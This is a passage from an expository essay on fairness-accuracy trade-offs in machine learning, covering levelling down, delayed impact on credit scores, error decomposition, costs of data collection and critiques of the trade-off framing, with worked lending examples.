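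Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran the introductory examples from two popular fairness libraries. With Fairlearn, they applied the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues to the Adult data, using decision trees deep enough to treat men and women differently. Each of the three constraints they tested raised one sex's rate and lowered the other's. Men's rate fell under demographic parity and equal opportunity, and women's fell under a constraint on true negative rates. Reweighing in AI Fairness 360 likewise raised the rate for women and lowered it for men on the German Credit data. Nothing in these tests limited the number of positive decisions, so the gains did not require the losses, which instead helped preserve accuracy.

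Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2022 study of computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods improved equal opportunity by lowering the average true positive rate in every group, including the groups they were meant to help. Standard reports don't show this because they give only the difference between the groups' rates.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates as a remedy. If the lender had to accept at least 80% of the repayers in each group, it could meet that minimum by lending to five of the 15 people in group B with a score of 0.4. This would add one error and leave decisions about group A unchanged. Somebody would still have to choose the minimum, and three of the five new borrowers would default.

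### Welfare and the worst-off group

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, treat a classifier as if a government were using it to distribute a good. In welfare economics, a planner maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities,

W = Σ wᵢuᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight on person i's welfare. Equal weights give the utilitarian total, while putting all the weight on whoever is worst off gives a rule that economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. Hu and Chen also work backwards from a set of decisions to the weights that would make it optimal. If a planner is equally willing to give the next loan to either of two people, and one would gain twice as much from it, the planner must be giving the other person's welfare twice the weight. Any classifier's decisions imply weights of this kind, whether or not its developers thought about them.

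Their main result concerns a support vector machine, which separates the two labels with a straight boundary, trained under the covariance constraint from *Fairness Constraints*. They measure a group's welfare by how many of its members receive the positive decision. Whenever the constraint affects the solution without being fully strict, it can be tightened by some amount that gives neither group more positive decisions. In some cases, a tighter constraint gives both groups fewer. For instance, acceptance rates might fall from 60% and 40% to 45% and 35%, which halves the gap. Always preferring the fairer classifier therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle, under which a change that makes everyone worse off is not an improvement.

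Hu and Chen's proof shows that tightening the constraint can do harm, but not that it typically does. The result also depends on the kind of model. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that when a lender can set a separate cut-off for each group, putting more weight on equal acceptance rates never raises the disadvantaged group's cut-off. In Hu and Chen's setting, both groups can lose because the same decision boundary applies to everyone and the covariance only approximates the real gap.

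An alternative to equalising the two groups' error rates is to minimise the higher one. The lender with evenly spread scores makes errors for 25% of group A and 28.75% of group B with a cut-off of 0.5. That cut-off already gives group B the fewest possible errors, so the worst-group objective would leave the rule unchanged. Equal error rates would require the lender to make more errors in group A. It could raise group A's cut-off to 0.694, which would deny loans to 19% of the group who would otherwise get them. The worst-group objective avoids this pointless harm but does nothing for group B.

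If the lender instead tried to raise the lowest acceptance rate, it would lower group B's cut-off. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that no group's acceptance rate falls as the lender gives this goal more weight. A lender that pursued the goal without regard to accuracy would accept everyone. A lender that chooses to help the worst-off group therefore still has to decide what the group should have more of and how many errors to tolerate in exchange.

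Liang, Lu, Mu and Okumura plot each group's error rate on its own axis. In their framework, one rule is better than another if it does at least as well on group A's error, group B's error and the gap between them, and strictly better on at least one. The frontier contains every rule that no other rule beats. For the lender with evenly spread scores, it starts at the most accurate rule, where the error rate is 25% for group A and 28.75% for group B. From there, group A's error rate rises steadily to 28.75%, while group B's doesn't change.

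A lender that cannot use group membership may have to harm both groups to narrow the gap between their error rates. Suppose its most accurate rule has an error rate of 10% in one group and 30% in the other, and no rule does better for either. Replacing a random half of its decisions with coin tosses would raise the error rates to 30% and 40%, which halves the gap. Unless some other rule achieves that gap with fewer errors, this one is on the fairness-accuracy frontier. Liu, Molinari and Velez give a condition, testable with data, under which the frontier includes only rules that cannot be made more accurate for one group without becoming less accurate for the other. If the condition fails, a policymaker who values fairness enough may choose a rule that is less accurate than an available alternative for one or both groups and more accurate for neither.

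### Is equality worth having for its own sake?

Such a policymaker could appeal to the view in political philosophy that equality has value even when it benefits nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit described what is now known as the levelling-down objection to this view. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that reduces the better-off to the level of everyone else is in one respect an improvement. Larry Temkin, another philosopher, accepts that conclusion but denies that it is absurd. He holds that equality is one value among several, so a change can be better for equality and much worse overall.

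On Temkin's view, the gap in the cancer example still matters, but hardly anyone would think closing it is worth five missed cancers. The case for equality is stronger when a rate measures a burden the state imposes. If a court detains harmless people from one group more often than those from another, the first group may have reason to think they matter less under the law. Equal false positive rates could then have value for that group even if the number of its members in jail stayed the same. Another argument for equality is political: a group that shares in a system's failures has more reason to demand a better system.

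Mittelstadt and colleagues consider levelling down as a means of social change but conclude that it can rarely be justified in practice. They argue that it can stigmatise the group it is meant to help and weaken solidarity between groups. They also point out that fairness researchers do not collect the evidence needed to justify it, and describe the field's position as "strict egalitarianism by default". That description fits methods that select a model by accuracy and a single gap between groups, but it is less fair to a developer who has compared the effects on each group and still prefers equality.

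Cooper and Abrams argue that strict equality leaves no room for policies such as affirmative action, but this confuses equal rates with equal treatment. Demographic parity requires the lender to accept people in group B at lower scores than people in group A, which is the kind of unequal treatment that critics of affirmative action object to. A parity constraint does rule out going beyond equal rates, for example to make up for loans that a lender wrongly refused in the past. But levelling down is stronger evidence against equating fairness with equality, because it shows that a constraint can be fully satisfied while the disadvantaged group gains nothing. Cooper and Abrams acknowledge in a footnote that a growing number of researchers use Rawlsian measures instead.

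### Unequal rates under a single standard

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) questions whether unequal error rates are a sign of unfair treatment. Applying the same cut-off to everyone produces unequal error rates when the groups' risks are distributed differently, which the paper calls the problem of infra-marginality.

A group's false positive rate can change even when the lender's decisions about existing applicants do not. In the first example, the lender accepts 15 of the 60 defaulters in group B, or 25%. If an advertisement attracted 40 more applicants from group B, all certain to default and all refused, the rate would fall to 15%, and the lender would look less generous to defaulters in that group.

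A lender can also equalize rates while applying different standards to each group. For the lender with evenly spread scores, cut-offs of 0.556 for group A and 0.444 for group B equalize the true positive rates, but someone in group A with a score of 0.53 is refused while someone in group B with a score of 0.47 is accepted. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that such adjustments can harm members of every group. In lending, the people harmed would be those in group A who are refused a loan they would have repaid and those in group B who take on a debt they cannot repay.

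One proposal is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and then treat people with similar risks alike. For example, women are less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women for this reason. Calibration isn't enough to rule out discrimination. A bank that scored applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, could have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy members of a minority who live in high-risk areas.

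This argument is convincing if the labels are right. If the records mislabel some of group B's repayers as defaulters, a single cut-off on the recorded score requires a higher true score from group B, so the lender is unknowingly applying two standards. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that biased labels can distort risk scores and say the problem has no easy solution. They suggest predicting outcomes that are less prone to bias, such as arrests for violent rather than minor crimes. Unequal error rates may still be a reason to investigate, since they can result from either the distribution of risk or a flaw in the data.

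### From the decision to its effects

In their bail study, Corbett-Davies and colleagues measure a rule by its "immediate utility", which excludes "the long-term, systemic effects of a decision rule". Accuracy in lending likewise does not measure what happens to the borrower afterwards.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, add one step to the usual model. A bank makes its loans, each borrower repays or defaults, and the borrower's credit score then rises or falls. If ρ(x) is the probability that someone with credit score x repays, the expected change in that person's credit score after a loan is

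Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where c₊ is the gain after repayment and c₋, a negative number, is the loss after a default. People whom the bank refuses keep the same credit score. Averaging over a whole group, with π(x) for the share of its members at x and τ(x) for the share of those whom the bank accepts, gives

Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)Δ(x).

A group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative. Suppose the bank lends to the safest members of a group first. The group's average initially rises because nearly all of them repay. It peaks when the next borrower would, on average, neither gain nor lose, then falls as the bank lends to people who are more likely to be hurt. With enough loans, the group ends up worse off than if the bank had lent to nobody.

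Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to any of the three outcomes. Demographic parity is especially likely to cause decline when the disadvantaged group is small, because the cheapest way for the bank to equalize acceptance rates is then to raise that group's rate. Equal opportunity often requires fewer extra loans, but it can also fail by reducing lending to the disadvantaged group. This happens when the bank already accepts a larger share of repayers in that group than in the other, even though it accepts a smaller share of the group overall.

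In this model, a bank that maximizes profit without a fairness constraint cannot cause decline if it is more cautious than its borrowers need to be. This is plausible for many lenders, since a bank can lose the whole loan but gain only the interest. Liu and colleagues also show that a bank that underestimates the disadvantaged group's credit scores lends to too few people in that group, which leaves more room for a fairness constraint to help.

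To see which outcome real credit scores might produce, the researchers used a sample of 301,536 scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. They compared Black and white borrowers, setting the groups at 18% and 82% of the population. The data gave the proportion of people at each score who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed that a default would lower a borrower's score by 150 points and a repayment would raise it by 75. Under these assumptions, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

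The results depended on the bank's costs. When a default cost four times as much as a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity and profit maximization changed it by about the same amount, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times as much, no constraint lowered the average score, because the bank had more to lose and made fewer loans. The score distribution and repayment rates are real, but the 150-point drop after a default and the 75-point gain after a repayment are assumptions, and the experiment did not follow any borrower after a loan.

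### The newly accepted borrowers

In the running example, a further 6.9% of group B get loans under demographic parity, or 347 people per 10,000 borrowers. If the recorded labels are right, 47% of these new borrowers repay and the rest default. If a fifth of the group's repayers are wrongly recorded as defaulters, 59% of the new borrowers repay.

Accuracy on true labels rises in the second case, but that does not mean that the new borrowers gain. With the figures from Liu and colleagues, they need a repayment rate of 67% for their average credit score to rise. If a default did only as much damage as a repayment did good, they would need 50%. The effects in points are as follows, with the averages for group B including the people whom the lender refuses:

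| Points for default and repayment | Recorded labels | Average change for the new borrowers | Average change in B, no constraint | Average change in B, demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −150 and +75 | Right | −44 | −1.4 | −4.4 |
| −150 and +75 | A fifth of B's repayers mislabelled | −17 | +12.3 | +11.1 |
| −75 and +75 | Right | −4 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| −75 and +75 | A fifth of B's repayers mislabelled | +14 | +17.6 | +18.5 |

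The constraint raises group B's average only in the last row. With the heavier penalty for default, no rate of mislabelling consistent with the records could bring the new borrowers' repayment rate to 67%. With equal gains and losses, the new borrowers benefit on average once the records mislabel about 5.6% of group B's repayers. True accuracy improves only above 9.6%, so between these two rates the constraint helps the new borrowers while reducing the lender's accuracy.

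In the first row, group B's average falls even without a constraint. The guarantee for a profit-maximizing bank does not apply, because this lender treats both kinds of error as equally bad and so lends to people with a 50% chance of repaying. The constraint raises group A's average gain from 9.4 points to 11.1, because the people in group A who lose their loans were too unlikely to repay to benefit from them. It therefore widens the gap in credit scores, although it is meant to help group B.

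A borrower's welfare depends on more than their credit score. A loan can pay for a car that gets someone to work, even if it hurts their score. Hu and Chen would count all 347 new loans as gains, while someone who looks only at credit scores would count 183 defaults as losses if the recorded labels are right. Both counts are incomplete, and we can't tell from an accuracy figure which is closer to the borrowers' interests.

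Liu and colleagues suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's average outcome directly, while limiting how much profit the bank gives up. They expect this to produce more loans than profit maximization, because they assume a cautious bank. With correct labels and the heavier penalty, the less cautious lender in the example would lend only to people with a score above two-thirds. The share of group B with a loan would fall from 37.5% to 17%, and the group's average credit score would rise by 2.5 points. Many applicants would resent being refused for their own good, so this alternative also needs the normative assumption that the bank is a better judge of their interests than they are.

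### When the population responds

A loan that changes borrowers also changes the data the lender uses for its next decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues use the same kind of model to ask whether a fairer rule might eventually be better for the lender too. They start with rules on the frontier for past data, let each rule change people's credit scores, and then apply it again to the resulting population.

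Accepting applicants just below the lender's break-even point costs the lender almost nothing at first. If they repay, their credit scores rise and they become more profitable customers. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if accepting a borderline applicant from the disadvantaged group leaves that person, on average, less costly to the lender than refusing would, then for any rule that gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer rule does at least as well on both the lender's costs and fairness, and better on at least one.

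This result holds when fairness means raising the lowest acceptance rate. When fairness means equal acceptance rates, it holds only if the lender gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses by refusing members of the other group, and the disadvantaged group does not overtake the other. A simulation with 500,000 applicants drawn from the same credit data compared the two aims. Raising the lowest acceptance rate lowered the cut-off for Black applicants, left the one for white applicants almost unchanged, and reduced the lender's later costs. Equalizing the rates also raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700. Because white applicants were 88% of the population, the lender lost more from refusing them than it gained from lending to more Black applicants. This levelling down harmed white applicants and removed the lender's long-run reason to be fair.

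The simulation assumed that a refusal lowers a credit score by 50 points, whereas Liu and colleagues assumed that it has no effect. In the running example with correct labels, the newly accepted borrowers lose 44 points on average, so they are worse off than if they had been refused under Liu and colleagues' assumption, but better off under the simulation's. Liu and colleagues say that a refused application has only a small effect compared with a default, so a 50-point penalty is probably too high for credit scores. A large penalty may suit other decisions better, such as refusing medical treatment to someone whose illness will progress.

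A lender's accuracy can improve in the second round even if borrowers are no better off. In another simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan leaves a credit score unchanged and defaulting lowers it by 150 points. Lending to more Black applicants then made the group less creditworthy, but the lender's accuracy improved because many borrowers who defaulted now had scores so low that refusing them was the correct decision. Measures based on wrongful refusals can be misleading in a similar way. If refusals damage people's prospects more than defaults do, a lender can reduce its wrongful refusals by refusing more people, because some of them later become unable to repay and no longer count as wrongly refused.

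In other models, intervention can help. According to Liu and colleagues, an earlier paper by Hu and Chen finds that requiring demographic parity in a market for temporary jobs can lead to a lasting, equitable outcome in the market for permanent ones. Whether the constraint helps or harms people in the long run therefore depends on the setting, particularly on whether the opportunity improves their prospects or exposes them to a loss.

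These results support Cooper and Abrams's claim that judging each decision on its own misses effects that matter to policymakers. They see a contradiction in the bail study, which aims to inform policy but maximizes immediate utility, though the study states that assumption openly. But considering longer-term effects does not always strengthen the case for a fairness constraint, as the decline in Black borrowers' credit scores shows.

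For bail, Cooper and Abrams suggest that detaining someone may itself lead to later arrests. In the bail study's formula, detaining a person with a risk of η adds η − c to the rule's score. If each detention also caused k further crimes on average, it would add η − c − k, and the court should raise its cut-off from c to c + k for everyone. The court would then detain fewer people, but it would have no reason to set different cut-offs for different groups unless detention caused more crime in one group than in another. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that long-run effects can justify different standards, for instance when a bank's lending changes the distribution of wealth, but they add that even then, requiring equal error rates could make matters worse.

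## Can more data remove the trade-off, and who has to supply it?

Better data change a lender's scores, which moves the whole frontier. Suppose the recorded labels are right and the lender with evenly spread scores obtains a new feature for group B, such as a record of bill payments. For a random share of the group, the feature reveals with certainty whether a person will repay, so that person's score becomes 0 or 1. Scores for the rest of the group don't change. The gaps below are in percentage points and apply when the lender has no fairness constraint.

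| Share of B whose outcome the feature settles | Accuracy, no constraint | Accuracy, demographic parity | Gap in acceptance rates | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 72.8% | 12.5 | 14.1 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 76.0% | 75.6% | 12.0 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 36% | 78.3% | 77.9% | 11.6 | 0 | 11.0 |

If the feature perfectly predicts the outcome for a fifth of group B, the lender is more accurate under demographic parity than it was without the feature or any constraint. But parity still adds about 36 errors per 10,000 borrowers, compared with 35 without the feature. The gap in acceptance rates hardly changes, because better prediction only moves group B's acceptance rate towards its base rate of 40%.

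Under equal opportunity, the trade-off disappears once the feature predicts the outcome with certainty for 36% of group B, since the most accurate rule then accepts 75% of repayers in each group. But the same data widens the gap in false positive rates, because the feature identifies defaulters in group B but not in group A.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, argue that developers should find out why a model makes more errors for one group before they constrain it. They imagine training the same kind of model on many random samples, and divide each group's error into three parts:

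- **Noise** is the error that remains even in the best possible prediction from the available features.
- **Bias** arises where the majority vote of the models differs from the best possible prediction. It is unrelated to label bias.
- **Variance** arises where individual models differ from the majority vote.

Their Theorem 1 states that a group's expected error is the sum of the three, so the disparity between two groups is

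|(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|.

When predictions are either right or wrong, the parts of the error need weights. Suppose some borrowers have a true score of 0.7, meaning a 70% chance of repaying. The best prediction is that they will repay, and 80% of the models predict this. The expected error is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%. Under the theorem, 20 points of this come from variance and 18 from noise. Noise contributes less than 30 points because a model that departs from the best prediction is sometimes right by luck. Where the majority vote differs from the best prediction, variance is subtracted, because the models that disagree with the majority reduce the error.

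| Part of the error | Typical reason for a gap between groups | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model |
| Variance | One group has few records | Data on more people |
| Noise | The features predict the outcome less well in one group | More features |

If the groups differ in noise, no model can equalize their expected errors unless it has more information or adds bias or variance. Fairness constraints usually add bias or variance. For example, the lottery that gave the lender equalized odds made decisions about group A worse. Chen and colleagues think this is justified only if the model is already close to the best possible one and nobody can measure additional useful features.

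Developers can estimate variance by resampling their data. Noise and bias are harder to estimate because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, the Bayes-optimal classifier is usually unknown. The analysis also does not address label bias. If the labels are wrong, more records only help a model learn the errors.

### More people: predicting income

Chen and colleagues used records of 32,561 people from the Adult data to test the effect of adding more records. They trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, without using sex as a feature. The models missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. Among people who were not high earners, they wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of men and 3.3% of women.

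They then varied the size of the training set. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. To estimate what unlimited data would do, they fitted curves of the form

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of records and δ is the error that would remain. They estimated that a gap of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain. The second gap was already about 8 points with the full dataset, so more records of the same kind would barely reduce it.

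The researchers looked for subgroups with large gaps to find out which features might help. Among executives and managers, the models missed 41.2% of the high-earning women but only 15.7% of the high-earning men. In other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54.3% and 46.1%. More detailed job categories might therefore help, though the researchers did not test this. The figures for unlimited data are extrapolations, and all the training sets came from the same dataset, so a lender that gathers new records from a different population may get different results.

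### More features: when one helps

Dutta and colleagues give an exact condition for when an extra feature makes a group's positive and negative cases easier to tell apart. According to their Theorem 3, the group's separability increases if and only if

I(X′; Y | X, Z = 0) > 0.

X stands for the existing features, X′ for the new one, Y for the label and Z = 0 for the disadvantaged group. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much X′ adds to the information X already gives about the label. For example, monthly income adds nothing if the lender already knows annual income. Any amount above zero meets the condition, so a feature can meet it and still make no practical difference. The theorem also assumes that the distributions are known, but with few records an extra feature can increase variance.

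Their example continues the one with exam scores, where unqualified people in group B averaged 1 and qualified people averaged 4. Group B now takes a second test, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2, with the same spread as before. Among people with the same label, the two scores are independent. Adding the second test raises group B's separability from 9/8 to 5/4, and the error exponent of the rule that satisfies equal opportunity from 0.5 to 0.68. The table converts these exponents into error rates and adds a case in which group A also takes the second test, with the same averages.

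| Who takes the second test | B's error, most accurate rule | B's error, equal opportunity | Loss in B | A's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.7% | 9.1% | 2.4 points | 2.3% |
| Group B only | 5.7% | 7.3% | 1.6 points | 2.3% |
| Both groups | 5.7% | 7.8% | 2.1 points | 2.0% |

The second test reduces the loss but does not remove it. To make group B as separable as group A was at first, the averages on the second test would have to differ by about 2.6 points instead of 1. If both groups take the test, decisions about group A improve too, so group B has to match a lower false negative rate.

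### Asking until the decision is clear

A lender does not have to collect the same features from everyone. In active feature acquisition, it asks for one feature at a time, much as a doctor orders tests until the diagnosis is reasonably certain. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, used this method to balance errors between groups. In the version that adapts to each person, the algorithm works as follows:

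1. Estimate the applicant's score from the features collected so far.
2. Stop if the score is above an upper limit or below a lower one.
3. Otherwise, request another feature, for example the one expected to change the score most.
4. Repeat until the score crosses a limit or no useful features remain.

The budget is a cap on the average number of features per applicant. People who are easy to classify need few features, which leaves more of the budget for the rest. On a Mexican household survey and two other datasets, allocating features this way usually gave lower error rates than a lottery with the same budget. But on the Adult data, the researchers could not achieve equalized odds between white and non-white people by giving the two groups different budgets.

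Bakker, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, derive the limits from a target for each person's expected error. They measure that error by 2p(1 − p), the average distance between a score of p and the outcome. For a target of β, the limits are

1/2 ± (1/2)√(1 − 2β).

A target of 0.32, for instance, gives limits of 0.8 and 0.2. An applicant with a long credit history might pass 0.8 at once, while one without might first have to show rent and electricity payments. In the Mexican survey, the method collected more features from rural households, which were harder to classify, although the limits were the same for everyone. With strict targets, it ran out of useful features for some people before reaching a limit, and reduced disparities less.

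Features can also differ in cost. In *On Fairness in Budget-Constrained Decision Making*, Bakker, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2019) give each feature j a cost c_j, which can represent money or privacy. Their algorithm chooses the feature with the largest expected change in score per unit of cost. They assume that c_j is the same for everyone. Cooper and Abrams object that disclosing gender identity harms transgender people more than others, because they face discrimination when they do so. The algorithm could use a separate cost for each person, but the lender would then need to know who is transgender before deciding whether to ask about gender identity.

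### The burden of supplying data

Cooper and Abrams also question whether anyone should collect more data on groups already under heavier surveillance. Their American examples include Black activists, Japanese Americans during the Second World War, Muslims after the attacks of September 2001, and transgender people. If a lender collects extra features only from group B, only group B gives up privacy to correct the disparity. Cooper and Abrams see the burden of surveillance as a further objective that researchers have left out of the optimisation.

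They propose treating surveillance as a constraint and asking how much of it is tolerable. The answer might be none, or it might be a few features chosen for their quality. They do not give a formula, but one version would be

minimise error, subject to disparity ≤ δ and f_B − f_A ≤ s,

where f_A and f_B are the average numbers of extra features that members of each group supply. In the exam example, setting s to 1 lets a college test only group B, and the loss in that group is 1.6 points. Setting s to 0 means testing both groups or neither. If the college tests both, the loss is 2.1 points and people who were never at a disadvantage also have to take the test. Equal burdens can therefore mean more surveillance overall, so the college might also want to limit the total.

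Dutta and colleagues reply that people seek jobs, loans and medical care willingly. A job candidate, for example, usually wants to move from a résumé check to an interview. They accept that the objection may hold for surveillance without consent, and add that institutions can collect extra features from everyone. Consent is a weaker defence when someone urgently needs a loan and can't easily refuse the lender's questions.

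In their 2021 paper, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that their method could increase the privacy burden on minority communities. They argue that it still collects less data than the usual practice of requiring every feature from everyone, and that this fits the data minimisation principle in European privacy law. The method does collect less data in total, but that does not resolve the complaint about how the burden is distributed.

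They also distinguish features collected for a decision from records collected for training. An applicant who supplies an extra feature may get a better decision, whereas people who supply training data may never use the system. They cite reports that a Google contractor had targeted dark-skinned homeless people in Atlanta to collect images for facial recognition. The surveillance objection is particularly convincing in cases like this, where the people who bear the burden may not be the ones who benefit.

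Some useful data require nothing new from the people concerned. The Census data that improved property tax assessments, for example, already existed and described neighbourhoods rather than individual owners. A lender that used such data would not need to ask applicants more questions, but it could judge them by their neighbours.

### People without records

Collecting less data can also harm a disadvantaged group. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Across the full sample, more training data reduced some of the differences between groups. If a hospital relied on such predictions, patients in the groups with the highest error rates would have good reason to want better data.

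Cooper wrote in 2020 that collecting extra data might be tolerable in healthcare but would "almost certainly" be unfair in mortgage decisions. That seems too strong for people whom lenders refuse because they have no credit history. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, report that about one in seven American households has an unmet need for small loans, often because they have little credit history. These households are disproportionately Black and Hispanic, and most have a regular income and usually pay their bills on time.

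Cai and colleagues give an example of a public-spirited lender with $2,000 and 13 applicants. Each loan costs $400, and checking an applicant's bill payments costs $50. Five applicants have good credit histories, and a loan to any of them produces an expected social benefit of $750. The other eight have no credit history. A loan would produce a benefit of $1,000 for half of them and nothing for the other half, but the lender can't tell the two groups apart without checking their bill payments.

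| Strategy | Expected loans to people with histories | Expected loans to people without | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 5 | 0 | $3,750 |
| Check all eight without histories | 0 | 4 | $4,000 |

Checking helps the group without histories and raises the total benefit, but the other group now gets no loans. Cai and colleagues suggest guaranteeing each group a minimum benefit to limit such effects. If a check cost more than about $67, the lender would do better to check nobody, and the group without histories would again get no loans. Even at $50 a check, all eight have to show the lender their payment records, and on average four of them still get no loan.

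## Does calling it a trade-off mislead?

Someone has to choose the labels, features, measures and possible decisions before anyone can calculate how much accuracy a fairness constraint removes. Cooper and Abrams, building on a shorter paper by Cooper, argue that presenting the result as a trade-off hides these choices and favours accuracy.

Cooper begins by observing that machine learning researchers usually state their mathematical assumptions, even awkward ones, so readers can judge where a result applies. One of Cooper's examples is batch normalization, a popular technique for speeding up the training of neural networks, whose inventors assumed that certain inputs are uncorrelated and admitted that this is false in practice. Cooper argues that value judgements also limit where a method applies, but that authors seldom write them down. For instance, some researchers have surveyed people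 to find out which mathematical definition of fairness best matches their intuitions. Choosing a definition this way assumes that people judge fairness well and broadly agree about it. Cooper uses the American dispute over affirmative action to question both assumptions.

Cooper and Abrams then give an example from optimisation, in which a company has a fixed amount of steel and can build cars or planes. If it already uses the steel as well as possible, building more cars means building fewer planes, and this trade-off can be drawn as a curve. Researchers who draw the same kind of curve for fairness and accuracy treat the two as competing goals, and Cooper and Abrams think this stops them from asking when the accurate decision is also the fair one.

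The usual vocabulary adds to the problem. Researchers often write about the "cost of fairness" but rarely about the cost of accuracy, so they have to justify only fairness. Some recommend that hospitals favour accuracy, because fairness might mean missing more cancers. Cooper and Abrams add that the mathematics makes such recommendations seem scientific, as if there were an optimal answer to a question that other fields have never settled.

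A valid proof can therefore support an unfair practice if it relies on labels distorted by past discrimination, on the idea that fairness means equal rates, or on extra data from people already under surveillance. Cooper and Abrams conclude that posing the problem as a trade-off may do more harm than good, and that researchers may need to reconsider whether to do so at all.

### Outside the model

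Part of this argument comes from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They use "framing trap" to mean the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. They argue that most research on fair machine learning examines the model and its data but leaves out the people and institutions that use the predictions.

In most American courts that use risk scores, judges may ignore the tool's recommendations or follow them selectively, so a guarantee about the recommendations may not hold for the decisions. The same can happen in lending. Suppose the lender with evenly spread scores adopts the cut-offs for demographic parity, but its loan officers apply them to only a random half of applicants and use the old cut-off of 0.5 for the rest. Although the officers add no bias, the gap in acceptance rates is 6.25 percentage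 points instead of zero. The lender also makes about 17 more errors per 10,000 borrowers than without the constraint, while the best rule with the same gap would add only 9.

A researcher could fix this by including the loan officers in the model, so the example is an argument for a larger optimisation problem. Selbst and colleagues have another objection that using a larger model doesn't resolve. It is illegal for an employer to fire someone because of their race but legal to fire the same person for a legitimate reason, and a fairness measure based only on outcomes cannot distinguish these cases because the outcome is identical.

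In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether courts' use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants can't easily challenge. In hiring, the more basic problem may be that a tool doesn't work. Investigators found that one video-interview tool scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. A tool that scored candidates at random would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds on average, so it could pass a bias audit.

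Narayanan therefore treats fairness measures as diagnostics and holds that nobody should use them as constraints. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) similarly argues that fairness measures are particularly vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Levelling down is an example, since it closes the measured gap without helping the disadvantaged group. But a complete ban on fairness constraints would go too far, because a constraint makes the lender's decisions more accurate on the true labels when records mislabel enough of group B's repayers.

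### Belief and action

Cooper and Abrams also draw on *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), in which the legal scholar Deborah Hellman separates what we should believe about a person from what we should do. Predictive parity concerns belief, because it ensures that a high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, while error rates concern action, because they bear on whether a court should use the label to detain people. Cooper and Abrams apply this distinction to the trade-off itself, treating accuracy as a matter of belief and fairness as a matter of action, so that the two could complement each other.

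This extension only partly works. The lender's scores express its beliefs about borrowers, and changing the cut-offs to satisfy demographic parity leaves those scores the same. Only the decisions change and become less accurate. The conflict is therefore between two standards for decisions, and distinguishing beliefs from decisions does not remove it. The distinction does show that a lender can accept less accurate decisions without knowing any less about its borrowers. However, some methods do make the scores less informative, such as those that remove information about group membership from the features during training.

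Hellman regards unequal error rates as a reason to suspect unfairness rather than proof of it, and sees more accurate prediction as the most promising remedy. For example, an algorithm could use race to decide which other traits to consider. Unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for black defendants, so ignoring race could make the predictions less accurate and less fair.

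Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, express a similar connection as an equation. For a score that is calibrated over the whole population,

weighted miscalibration within groups + weighted error imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence.

The mean squared error, the average squared distance between score and outcome, is 0.1575 for the lender's 200 borrowers. Group A makes up 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, a difference in prevalence of 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.1575 = 0.0315. The scores are calibrated within each group, so the whole amount comes from error imbalance. Repayers in group A score 0.1625 higher on average than those in group B, and defaulters score 0.10 higher. Each difference has a weight of 0.12, and 0.12 × (0.1625 + 0.10) = 0.0315.

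More accurate scores reduce the total, and perfect scores make it zero. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are best viewed as complements in problems with two outcomes. However, differences in opposite directions can cancel out. In the earlier example where both groups repay at a rate of 50%, the total is zero, but repayers' scores average 0.82 in group A and 0.56 in group B, while defaulters' scores average 0.18 and 0.44. The equation also leaves out demographic parity, which even a perfect predictor can violate.

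### Is the trade-off a myth?

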